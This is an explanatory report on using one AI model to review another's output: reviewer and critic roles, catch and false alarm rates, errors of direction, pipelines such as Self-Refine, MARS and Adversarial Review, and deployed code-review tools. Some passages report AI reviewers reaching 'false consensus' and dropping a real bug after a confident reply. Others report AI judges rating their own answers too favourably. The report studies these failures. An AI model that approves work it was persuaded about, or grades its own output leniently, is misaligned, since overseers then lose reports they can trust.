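# Using One AI Model to Review Another's Output: Role Separation, Adversarial Reviewers and Errors of Direction

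## What is AI review of AI output, and what is a direction error?

AI review of AI output means having a language model check work that a language model produced. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text or computer code in response to instructions. The work may be software, a report, a mathematical proof or a research plan. The reviewing model looks for faults and returns a list of problems or a verdict. People use AI review mostly because models produce work faster than people can read it.

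The practice is already common among software teams. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed it. Some 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents (models that write and change code with little supervision) to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the result. The figure is also based on what respondents said about their organisations, not on a count of reviews.

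In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it joins the shared code base. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

### Who does what

The *author* is the model that produces the work under review. A *reviewer* is a model that examines the work and reports faults or a verdict. For example, if an author writes a function to average a list of numbers, a reviewer might report that the function will crash on an empty list. A *critic* is a model that challenges the reviewer's report, perhaps by objecting that the function can never receive an empty list. A *judge*, which may be a model or a person, decides between the two claims. In research on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that is too hard or too voluminous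 for people to check unaided, "critic" has a slightly different meaning: a model that criticizes the work itself, for a person or another model to weigh.

A *panel* is a group of several reviewers whose reports are combined into one result. The *criteria* are the things a reviewer is told to check, such as security holes, arithmetic or clarity of style. One model can fill more than one of these roles. *Self-review* is when a model reviews its own work. The 47% in the LeadDev survey probably includes much self-review, although respondents did not say whether the reviewing agent ran on the same model as the writing agent. Pipelines differ widely in how they arrange the roles, but two rates can measure any of them.

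### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A reviewer can fail by passing flawed work or by flagging sound work. The *catch rate* is the share of flawed outputs that review flags (statisticians call it recall). The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that review wrongly flags. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 reports, 50 of them flawed, with these invented results:

| | Flawed reports | Sound reports | Total |
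|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Passed | 10 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 15 out of 150, or 10%. Neither figure means much alone, because a reviewer that flags everything has catch and false alarm rates of 100%.

How far to trust a flag depends on how common flaws are, as well as on the two rates. In the table, 40 of the 55 flags are right, about 73%. If the same reviewer checks 200 reports of which only 10 are flawed, it will catch 8 of them and raise 19 false alarms among the 190 sound ones. Only 8 of those 27 flags are right, about 30%, even though the two rates are unchanged.

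Software testers have long faced this trade-off. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) call a checking technique "optimistic" if it may accept programs that lack the property it checks for, and "pessimistic" if it may reject programs that have it. Erring only on the pessimistic side, which looks safe, often produces a very large number of spurious reports, they write, and a person cannot cope with a long list of supposed faults that are mostly false alarms.

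Current habits guard better against false alarms than against misses. In the LeadDev survey, as Kerner reported, 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. Such a person would dismiss many of the 15 false alarms in the table but would never see the 10 flawed reports that the reviewer passed. To estimate a catch rate, a team needs a record of the faults that got through or a test set with known faults. Only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, the faults that reach live software.

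### Local errors and direction errors

To measure either rate, someone must first decide what counts as a flaw. A *local error* is a fault that a reader can point to in one place, such as a bug, a wrong figure or an invalid step in a proof. A *direction error* is a fault of aim or framing, as when the work answers the wrong question, serves the wrong goal or rests on a premise that somebody should have challenged.

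Suppose a charity texts people reminders to get vaccinated and wants to know whether the reminders got more people vaccinated. It gives an AI author records of who received a text and who booked an appointment. The author compares people who received a text with those who didn't, and writes a report showing that reminders raised bookings. The code is correct, the figures are accurate and the prose is clear.

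Three AI reviewers then examine the report. The code reviewer reruns the analysis and finds no bug. The figures reviewer confirms that each number in the text matches the code's output. The prose reviewer finds that the writing is clear and that no sentence goes beyond the figures. All three pass the report, though nobody measured vaccinations.

Bookings can rise without more people being vaccinated. Some people book and never turn up. Others would have walked into the clinic without an appointment, and if the texts mainly prompted those people to book, bookings rose but the number of people vaccinated did not. The reminders may well have worked, but the charity cannot tell from this report, which it commissioned to find out.

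Counting bookings was understandable, because people who check things for a living often replace a property that is hard to check with an easier one. Pezzè and Young approve of this practice, but in their account anything that passes the easier check must be certain to have the property that matters. Bookings don't meet that condition. The report would still have been sound if it had opened by stating that the records cannot settle the question about vaccinations, and then offered bookings as partial evidence.

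The kind of error can depend on how a claim is worded. If the author had written that reminders raised *vaccinations*, the error would have been local, because the prose reviewer could have pointed to that sentence and objected that the data cover only bookings. The author worded its claim carefully, so no sentence is false, but the report as a whole does not match the request.

A direction error can also be in the request itself. The charity might have asked which of two wordings brings more people to a clinic that has no free appointments for the next three months. An author could then compare the wordings flawlessly and still serve the charity badly. The useful response would have been to challenge the premise that wording was the obstacle.

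A reversed sign or effect is a local error in the sense used here, not a direction error. If the report had stated that reminders lowered bookings when the data show that they raised them, a statistician might say that the effect has the wrong direction. But a reviewer can find the number, compare it with the data and correct it.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers drew a very similar distinction decades ago, between verification and validation. *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of UC Irvine course slides, gives the usual summary, which comes from the engineer Barry Boehm. Verification means asking "Am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "Am I building the right product?"

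The formal definitions in the same slides, taken from a 1984 article by Boehm, are narrower than the slogan. Verification checks whether the products of one development phase meet the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation checks whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. Read strictly, both compare the product with a document, which may itself be wrong. The definition in the 2004 edition of the engineering standard IEEE 1012, as quoted in the US Department of Energy's *Validation* entry, partly fixes this. It includes evidence that the software "solves the right problem" and satisfies its intended use and its users' needs.

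Pezzè and Young define verification as a check of consistency between two descriptions, such as a design and the code that implements it. Validation compares a description with actual needs, and it necessarily involves human judgment, which leaves room for misunderstanding and disagreement. They call a system "dependable" if it is consistent with its specification and "useful" if it meets its real goals. A system can be dependable without being useful because people make mistakes when they write specifications.

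The charity's three reviewers were all doing verification. The code reviewer compared the code with the planned analysis, the figures reviewer compared the numbers with the output, and the prose reviewer compared the sentences with the numbers. If the plan already named bookings as the outcome, all three reviewers would find no discrepancy, and the mistake would remain in the final text.

Boehm (1979) argued in *Software Engineering* that engineers could not stop at verification. In his view, an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification into a correct program has not done the whole job, which includes developing an appropriate specification and making sure that the result is useful. In one of his cases, programmers on an order-processing project worked "top-down", starting from a general description of the system and refining it step by step into code. By his account, they did this beautifully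 but had put too little effort into defining the proper "top". The finished system was more inefficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced.

A specification that was right at the start can also go out of date. Boehm cited one IBM software organisation where the requirements of an average project changed by 25% during the project. A reviewer who checks the product against the original document would miss those changes.

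Engineers have used separate teams to check software whose failure could cost lives. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on NASA's Space Shuttle programme, a committee wrote that such a team must form its own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. The committee considered this fresh viewpoint critical for detecting subtle errors in the requirements, design and code. It was warier of review teams that work alongside the developers and share their checklists, because they risk approving a faulty group decision without noticing the fault. AI reviewers that all work from the author's brief run a similar risk.

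### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statisticians have their own name for a direction error. Their students learn about two kinds of mistake in testing a hypothesis: declaring an effect that is not there, and missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". (Some later writers use "type III error" for a significant result with the wrong sign, which is a different thing and, in the terms above, a local error.)

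Kimball worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and drew most of his cases from his own experience. In one, an engineer studying corrosion brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes. His method could not detect particles below 0.7, and he wanted to estimate the mean and variance of the sizes, assuming they followed a normal distribution. The statistician was busy and handed him a paper on truncated normal distributions, which have one end cut off. This was a perfectly good answer to the question the engineer had asked.

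But the 19 numbers were diameters set by the engineer's choice of measurement times, not a sample of particles. He had let particles settle in a liquid and measured, at each chosen time, what percentage were larger than a given diameter. The percentages were the actual data, so the problem called for a different method, probit analysis, which fits a curve to percentages. The mistake came to light by luck, when one of the engineer's results fell far outside the range of a table he needed. He first checked his arithmetic, which was correct.

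In another case, a geneticist wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations. His neutron source also gave off gamma rays, which made up about 7% of the dose, so he reduced the neutron doses by 7% to correct for them. The statistician accepted the corrected doses without asking about the correction, fitted a line to each experiment and tested whether the slopes differed. The correction removed the gamma rays from the dose, but the mutation counts still included the mutations they had caused. The solution was to analyse both experiments together, treating the mutation rate at an uncorrected dose *w* as *a* + *b*₁(0.07*w*) + *b*₂(0.93*w*), where *a* is the rate without radiation, *b*₁ the effect of gamma rays and *b*₂ the effect of neutrons. This error is close to a local one, since anyone who asked about the correction could have identified it.

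Kimball blamed such errors on poor communication. The client leaves out the background, or thinks he can frame the question himself, and the consultant does not press him. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, a later paper on the same failing, argues that many statisticians pursue questions that are easier to handle mathematically instead of working out precisely what the researcher needs to know. The charity's report shows some of both problems. Bookings were in the records and easy to count, and nobody asked the charity whether they were an adequate measure.

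Kimball also saw why nobody could say how common these errors are. People learn only of the errors that somebody corrects, and he supposed that many more were never discovered for each one that was. The table of counts above has the same problem. Suppose that 10 of its 150 "sound" reports answered the wrong question and the reviewer passed all ten. The true catch rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the team would still report 80%. If the reviewer had flagged one of the ten, the team would have recorded it as a false alarm.

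## How are review pipelines built?

Anyone who builds a review pipeline has to decide what each model sees, who may change the work and when the process stops. These decisions limit which faults a review can find. For instance, if the charity's three reviewers had received the report without the charity's request, none of them could have noticed that the two did not match.

### Self-review and revision

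In the simplest design, one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this loop that later studies use as a point of comparison. It uses three prompts. The first instructs the model to write a draft. The second contains the task and the current draft, with instructions to give feedback that identifies a specific passage and proposes a specific change. The third contains the task, every earlier draft and all the feedback, with instructions to write a new version. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that nothing more needs fixing, or after a fixed number of rounds, which Madaan and colleagues capped at four.

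The benefit depended on the task. With GPT-4, then a leading model, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but the share of correct answers on school mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to a failure to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" on 94% of the mathematics problems, although only about 75% of its first answers were right, so it flagged at most about a quarter of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five percentage points.

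### One separate reviewer

The next design moves the review into a separate call. A call is a single request to a model, which sees only the text in that request. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested this design on programming tasks. Their reviewer received the original request word for word and the finished code, without the author model's reasoning. It was told to look only for bugs, unhandled edge cases and logic errors, and to end with either APPROVE or NEEDS_CHANGES. The author model then edited the code once and the process stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled both roles, so this was still self-review as defined earlier.

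The reviewer can also come from another developer, and it can have permission to edit. Researcher, a Microsoft Copilot agent that writes reports, has an optional step called Critique. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft, then Anthropic's Claude checks and improves it before the user receives it. This avoids sending comments back to the author, but the reviewer's own changes reach the user unreviewed unless somebody adds another check.

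*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best earlier system, Perplexity Deep Research, on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks. Because Perplexity Deep Research is another company's product, the gap reflects every difference between the two products. Isolating the effect of the review step would require comparing Researcher with and without Critique.

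### Parallel reviewers and a meta-reviewer

*MARS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) proposes a design modelled on scientific peer review. It is meant to use less computation than multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

In MARS (Multi-Agent Review System), the author writes an answer along with its reasoning steps. Several reviewers each receive the question, the reasoning and the answer. Without seeing one another's reports, they each return a decision to accept or reject, a confidence score and a justification. A meta-reviewer, called a judge in this report, then reads the question, the answer and all the reviews. If it accepts the answer, the process ends. Otherwise, it writes a single set of reasons and suggestions, and the author revises. The new answer goes through the same steps until the meta-reviewer accepts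 one or the loop reaches its limit. Wang and colleagues allowed one revision in their experiments. They withheld the individual reviews from the author so that it would not have to sort through overlapping or contradictory comments.

One of their examples is a puzzle about four dogs. The first weighs 10 pounds, and each later dog weighs a multiple of the one before. The author correctly worked out that the last dog weighs 22 times as much as the first, but then set that product equal to 10 and concluded that the last dog weighed 10 pounds. One reviewer noticed that this contradicted the stated weight of the first dog. Another rejected the answer with only a vague complaint about the calculations. The meta-reviewer told the author to correct the calculation, and the author arrived at 220 pounds.

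Models tend to overstate their confidence, so Wang and colleagues calibrated each reviewer's score with the probabilities that the model had assigned to its own tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a review of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is exp[(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*], the geometric mean of the probabilities. The score measures how predictable the wording was, so a mistaken review could still score well if it was conventional and fluent.

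On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Wang and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, in every role. MARS was correct on 48.3% of questions, debate on 47.5%, and a single answer with step-by-step reasoning on 43.3%. Each figure is an average of three runs on 100 questions, which is too few to separate MARS from debate. The two differed much more clearly in token use, with MARS using 7,903 tokens per question and debate 17,083. MARS scored five points higher than a single answer but used nearly twelve times as many tokens, since a single answer took only 677.

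A mistaken rejection can also lead the author model to abandon a correct answer. Wang and colleagues prompted the author model to insist on its answer if it disagreed with the meta-reviewer, but acknowledged that they could not guarantee this would work.

### A reviewer and a critic

In MARS, no reviewer ever has to defend its report. Qiu and Gill built Adversarial Review around that missing exchange, with one reviewer and one critic. It works as follows:

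1. The author produces a version of the work, which may be code or a plan, and keeps a log of what has changed.
2. The reviewer examines this version and writes a review. From here until step 5, nobody may edit the work.
3. The critic receives the original request, the work and the review. It identifies any flags that are not real bugs, names any real bugs that the reviewer missed, and ends with AGREE or DISAGREE.
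4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a new review and the critic examines that one. They continue until they agree, or for at most five rounds.
5. If the first review found no flaws and the critic agreed with it immediately, the process stops and the work stands. Otherwise the author edits the work to address the agreed review, and a new version goes back to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 form the inner loop, which produces only text about a frozen version of the work. The work itself changes only in the outer loop. Qiu and Gill separated the two so that the agents would not rewrite a solution together while they still disagree about what is wrong with it.

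The stopping condition in step 5 is the *first-pass termination rule*. If the reviewer flags a bug and the critic convinces it that the bug is not real, the author must still go through another round, even though both the reviewer and the critic now consider the work sound. The rule guards against approvals that one agent talked the other into, but it may also lead to unnecessary code edits.

Qiu and Gill compared six methods on 105 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a standard test set of programming problems. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role.

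| Method | Agents | Passed, all 105 tasks | Passed, 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (no review) | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

(The paper's running text also gives 85% for MARS, but the gaps it reports between methods fit the 82% in its results table.)

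Adversarial Review beat MARS by about five tasks out of 105, which could easily be chance. Its lead of about ten tasks over no review is less likely to be. But the critic may not account for all of that lead, because the methods also differed in how often the author could revise. The author edited once with one or two reviewers, went through up to two rounds with MARS, and had to keep revising under Adversarial Review until a version passed. The experiment did not test a single reviewer with as many rounds as Adversarial Review, so its results cannot separate the effect of the critic from the effect of more revision.

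### False consensus

The next experiment tested the quality of the reviews. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) had collected 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base, along with human engineers' review comments. Qiu and Gill ran only the inner loop on 100 pull requests, with no author to edit anything. Another model, GPT-5.2, matched the AI's comments to the human ones.

They scored the results with a measure called F1. It combines precision *P*, the share of the AI's comments that match a human comment, with recall *R*, the share of human comments that the AI matched:

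F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Low precision or low recall lowers the F1 score. An AI reviewer also loses precision when it reports a real bug that no human mentioned, so F1 partly measures how closely its comments match those of the original reviewers. The same caution applies to Kumar's finding that eight models, shown only the proposed change, detected 15% to 31% of the issues that people had raised.

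Adversarial Review had the lowest F1 on this test, at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two reviewers. In one of the cases Qiu and Gill examined to find out why, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few hedged concerns. The critic accepted all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. GPT-5.2 classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

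In another case the reviewer approved the change, and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then dropped its objection and switched to AGREE, so the final review left out a real bug that MARS had caught. Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*. Their protocol pushed the two agents towards agreement, and a confident reply was enough to produce it. This is worse than a miss in one respect, because someone who reads only the final verdict would think a second agent had confirmed the approval.

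Qiu and Gill responded by rewriting the prompts. The critic now had to choose one of three verdicts, and each verdict required a particular response:

- AGREE means that the critic accepts the review. The reviewer keeps every flag unchanged.
- DISAGREE_EVIDENCE means that the critic can cite code that contradicts a flag. The reviewer revises the flag or drops it.
- DISAGREE_CONCERN means that the critic doubts a flag but cannot cite code against it. The reviewer must find code that confirms the bug and keep the flag, or find code that refutes it and drop the flag.

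The reviewer in the earlier example reported that an averaging function would crash on an empty list. A critic who objects that the list can never be empty would now have to cite the line of code that guarantees this. Without such a line, the objection counts only as a concern, and the reviewer may not withdraw the flag just to end the argument.

The new prompt also required the reviewer to add any bug that the critic listed as missed. This was probably the more important change in the false-consensus case, because the reviewer had raised no flag for the critic to dispute. The instruction could make the other failure worse by letting a critic's speculative additions into the review. Qiu and Gill introduced the changes together and did not measure their separate effects.

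With the new prompts, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of any method on this test. However, Qiu and Gill wrote the evidence rule after studying failures on these 100 pull requests and measured the improvement on the same 100, so some of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to that sample. They did not test it on fresh data, although Kumar's collection contains another 250 pull requests.

The third experiment cannot fill the gap, because it used the older critic with two verdicts. It covered SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, where a solution counts if it passes hidden tests. Adversarial Review solved 75.2%, MARS 72.6% and the same coding agent without review 71.6%. Adversarial Review solved 18 more problems than the agent without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. It also required the author agent to write a plan and get it through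 review before writing any code. The other two methods had no planning stage, so planning alone might account for part of the difference.

The loop helped in one case from this experiment and hurt in another. In the first, clearing a plot in the plotting library matplotlib erased settings that hid some of the axis labels. The other two methods wrote patches that restored the settings after the reset. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic objected. The author then changed the reset so that it kept the settings, and only this patch passed the tests.

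The other case was a request to add one option to the astronomy library astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the request. The author then wrote extra code to handle this, and the patch failed. The agent working without review had solved the problem in 24 lines.

### Rules for combining verdicts

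When several reviewers report separately, the pipeline needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one. The simplest rules count flags. If three reviewers each have a chance *p* of flagging a given piece of work, and they err independently, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The chance that at least two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, and the chance that all three do is *p*³.

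Suppose each reviewer has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Setting *p* to 0.6 for flawed work and 0.1 for sound work gives the catch rate and false alarm rate for each rule. The last column shows how many flags would be right if a quarter of the work were flawed, as in the earlier example of 200 reports.

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
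| One reviewer alone | 60% | 10% | 67% |
| Any flag | 93.6% | 27.1% | 54% |
| Majority | 64.8% | 2.8% | 89% |
| Unanimity | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99% |

The "any flag" rule suits work where missing a fault would do serious harm and somebody has time to check the flags. A majority vote mostly reduces false alarms and barely improves the catch rate. Unanimity misses nearly four flawed reports in five, and would make sense only if acting on a false alarm were very harmful. All these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Combining reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes would help less.

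A majority vote improves the catch rate only if each reviewer is more likely than not to notice the fault. If each of the three has a 10% chance of noticing some unusual kind of flaw, acting on any flag would catch it 27.1% of the time. A majority vote would catch it only 2.8% of the time, much less often than a single reviewer would, because it discards a flag raised by only one reviewer.

A pipeline can also combine reviews without counting votes. When Qiu and Gill ran MARS, they told the meta-reviewer to prefer whichever position rested on concrete evidence, not to count votes. Another option is to collect every flag and then check each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the checking step keeps 90% of the flawed reports caught by the "any flag" rule and clears 80% of the sound reports the rule wrongly flags. The combined catch rate would be 84.2% and the false alarm rate 5.4%. The catch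 rate would be much higher than with a majority vote, with a modest increase in false alarms.

*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to scientific papers. One model reads the paper and lists criteria suited to it, and a separate reviewer applies each criterion. Another model plays the paper's author and contests each flag using evidence from the text. Because it did not write the paper, this report counts it as a critic. Each dispute lasts at most three rounds, after which the system discards flags with too little support. Zou and colleagues found that this removed roughly 40% to 60% of the original flags. That figure measures how strict the filter is, but does not by itself show how many of the discarded flags were mistaken.

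### Two deployed systems

Such tools look less widely used when developers report their own habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that only 12% relied on another AI tool to check code written by an AI agent, and 21% relied on another developer. The 47% in the LeadDev survey referred to whole organisations.

Anthropic sells a system that searches widely and then filters. According to its *Code Review* documentation, several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue. A verification step then checks the candidate bugs against how the code behaves. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. Voting would make little sense here, because agents with different assignments would rarely report the same bug.

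By default, the agents look for bugs that would break working software. A team can change what the agents look for by writing a file of instructions, which the system gives to every agent as its highest priority. The system never approves or blocks a change, so people make that decision. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

Anthropic uses its code review system on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Neither figure measures the share of bugs the system catches, and the second probably understates its errors, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it.

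In *Building a better Bugbot*, Kaplan describes how an early version of Bugbot, made by the software company Cursor, examined each change eight times in parallel. Each pass received the parts of the change in a different random order, which nudged the model towards different lines of reasoning. The system grouped similar bugs, dropped any that only one pass had found, and sent the rest to a validator model to remove false alarms. Kaplan calls this "majority voting", but under the rule he describes, two of the eight passes were enough to keep a bug.

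Cursor judges Bugbot by its *resolution rate*, the share of reported bugs that developers fix before they merge the change. Across 40 major experiments, the rate rose from 52% to more than 70%, while the number of bugs reported per run increased from 0.4 to 0.7. A developer fixing a bug is reasonable evidence that the report was useful, but the resolution rate excludes bugs that Bugbot failed to report.

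The largest gains came when Cursor replaced Bugbot's fixed sequence of passes with a single agent that could use tools and decide where to investigate further. Kaplan reports that the agent consistently fetched the extra context it needed. Kumar, by contrast, found that all eight models reviewed worse when the prompt contained more of the surrounding code, even though the longest prompts had only about 500 more tokens than the shortest. Kumar gave the models a fixed selection of material, whereas Bugbot's agent could look for whatever each change required.

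## Does it help to separate the reviewer from the author?

People who build review pipelines often call a reviewer "separate" or "independent", which can mean three things. The reviewer may be the author model with a new prompt in the same conversation. It may be the same model in a fresh context, where it sees the work but not the conversation that produced it. Or it may be a different model.

| Form of separation | What it removes | What reviewer and author still share |
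|---|---|---|
| New prompt | The instruction to produce the work | The conversation and the model |
| Fresh context | The author's reasoning and earlier drafts | The model and, usually, the request |
| Different model | Some of the author's habits and gaps in knowledge | Usually the request |

A reviewer that is a different model from the author nearly always starts with a fresh context. Comparing it with a model that reviews its own work in the same conversation therefore changes both the model and the context.

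### A new prompt

The best-known argument against self-review comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer one. When OpenAI's gpt-4.1 reviewed and revised its answers to graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. The drop is small, and unlike current models, gpt-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers.

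One possible cause is that a model handles its own text differently from text by others. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors from outside. If that is the cause, the same model should review better in a fresh session, where the work appears to come from someone else.

### A fresh context

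Song tested whether separating the reviewer from the author helps, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed every piece under four conditions, and Song scored the reports with F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Review by the same model | What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
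| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The request and the work | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat only the second review in the same session. Its lead over a single self-review could be chance. An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim, but Song narrowed it after leaving out one self-review run whose records could not be verified. With that run included, the fresh session would have beaten all three alternatives by a significant margin.

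The reviewer did slightly worse when it could also see the request, though the difference was not quite significant. This is a poor reason to withhold the request, since a reviewer needs it to spot where the work doesn't match what was asked. A reviewer can find many of the errors Song planted, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions, from the work alone.

A more striking case is *ProofCouncil* (2026), in which Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues built a system to work on open mathematical problems and entered it in FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems. GPT-5.5-Pro acts as both the author and the reviewer, which they call a critic. The reviewer keeps its history from round to round so that it can follow the author's progress, and the system resets it every three rounds. If a reviewer with history accepts a proof, a fresh copy of the model examines it again. The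 system returns the proof as a solution only if the fresh copy accepts it too.

On the tenth problem, the reviewer with history accepted seven versions of the proof, and a fresh reviewer rejected all seven. The human referees later found only partial progress in the submission and asked for major revisions, so the rejections appear to have been right. After several rounds of objections, a reviewer may check only whether the author has dealt with them and no longer check whether the whole proof holds. That explanation is a guess, since Schmitt and colleagues did not test it.

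A single problem is thin evidence, and a reviewer that rejects most proofs would also have rejected all seven. On the third problem, the system's reviewer wrongly rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On the eighth, it made the opposite mistake and accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported technical claim. The referees judged the system's solutions to six of the ten problems correct up to minor revisions. Technical errors prevented it from submitting a solution to one of the other four. A single query to GPT-5.5-Pro solved four of the nine problems on which the two can be compared, at about $12 per problem, compared with $350 for the system.

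Schmitt and colleagues also collected open problems from working mathematicians and received comments on 21 of the system's outputs. No mathematician reported an error in an output that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two outputs had correctly solved an easier problem than the one the mathematician meant. These are direction errors, and the fresh reviewer did not prevent them. Removing the author's reasoning doesn't help if the same model misreads the problem in the same way. Schmitt and colleagues explain that the reviewer shares the author's reading of the problem, so catching such a mistake takes an expert who knows what the problem was supposed to mean.

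### Self-preference

Using a different model is also meant to avoid *self-preference*, the tendency of a model to judge its own output too favourably. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own writing, such as news summaries, and favoured it. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined tasks with known answers and found that much of the preference was deserved. Undeserved preference persisted particularly where the judge had done badly on the task.

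Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, controlled for differences in answer quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. They measured bias as the average rank an answer received from the other seven models, minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it.

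All eight models favoured their own answers in the rankings, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the models' names reduced the bias slightly, so hiding them is not a remedy. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or to reasoning like their own. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, and a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven were wrong.

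Much of the earlier evidence for self-preference is weaker than it looked. A judge that got a hard question wrong may also be unsure which of two answers is better, and choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies with a control for this. They replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often chose that one too. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

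Ansari and colleagues did not use this control. An unsure judge tends to push its rankings towards the middle, which would rank a weak model's answers too high and could explain part of their result. This does not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's rankings well, because Sol placed its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges placed them slightly below the middle of the list.

Precise criteria don't remove a judge's bias toward its own answers either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used coding and instruction-following tasks where a program can check each yes-or-no criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark it as met if the answer was their own. The effect was much clearer on code than on instruction-following. A majority vote among judges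 from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used several leading models as judges and found no strong sign that they graded answers from their own family more leniently. Together, these studies suggest that self-preference is real in some current models, varies with the task, and is smaller than the first measurements implied.

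### A different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of self-review with review by other models. It covers 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku, science and general knowledge. One model answered each problem, and a reviewer marked the answer correct or incorrect. The reviewer was the same model, another model from the same family, or a model from a different family.

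Lu and colleagues measured the benefit by *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the author's answers that are right. If the author's accuracy is *a*, the reviewer's catch rate *c* and its false alarm rate *f*, then

gain = *a*(1 − *f*) / [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)] − *a*

In the earlier invented example, 150 of 200 reports were sound, so *a* is 75%. The reviewer passed 145 reports, and 135 of those (93%) were sound. The gain is therefore 18 percentage points.

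Verifier gain estimates how much a team's results would improve if it discarded each rejected answer and asked for another until the reviewer accepted one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. It does not account for the number of attempts needed, so a reviewer that accepted one answer in fifty could have an excellent gain and still be too slow to use.

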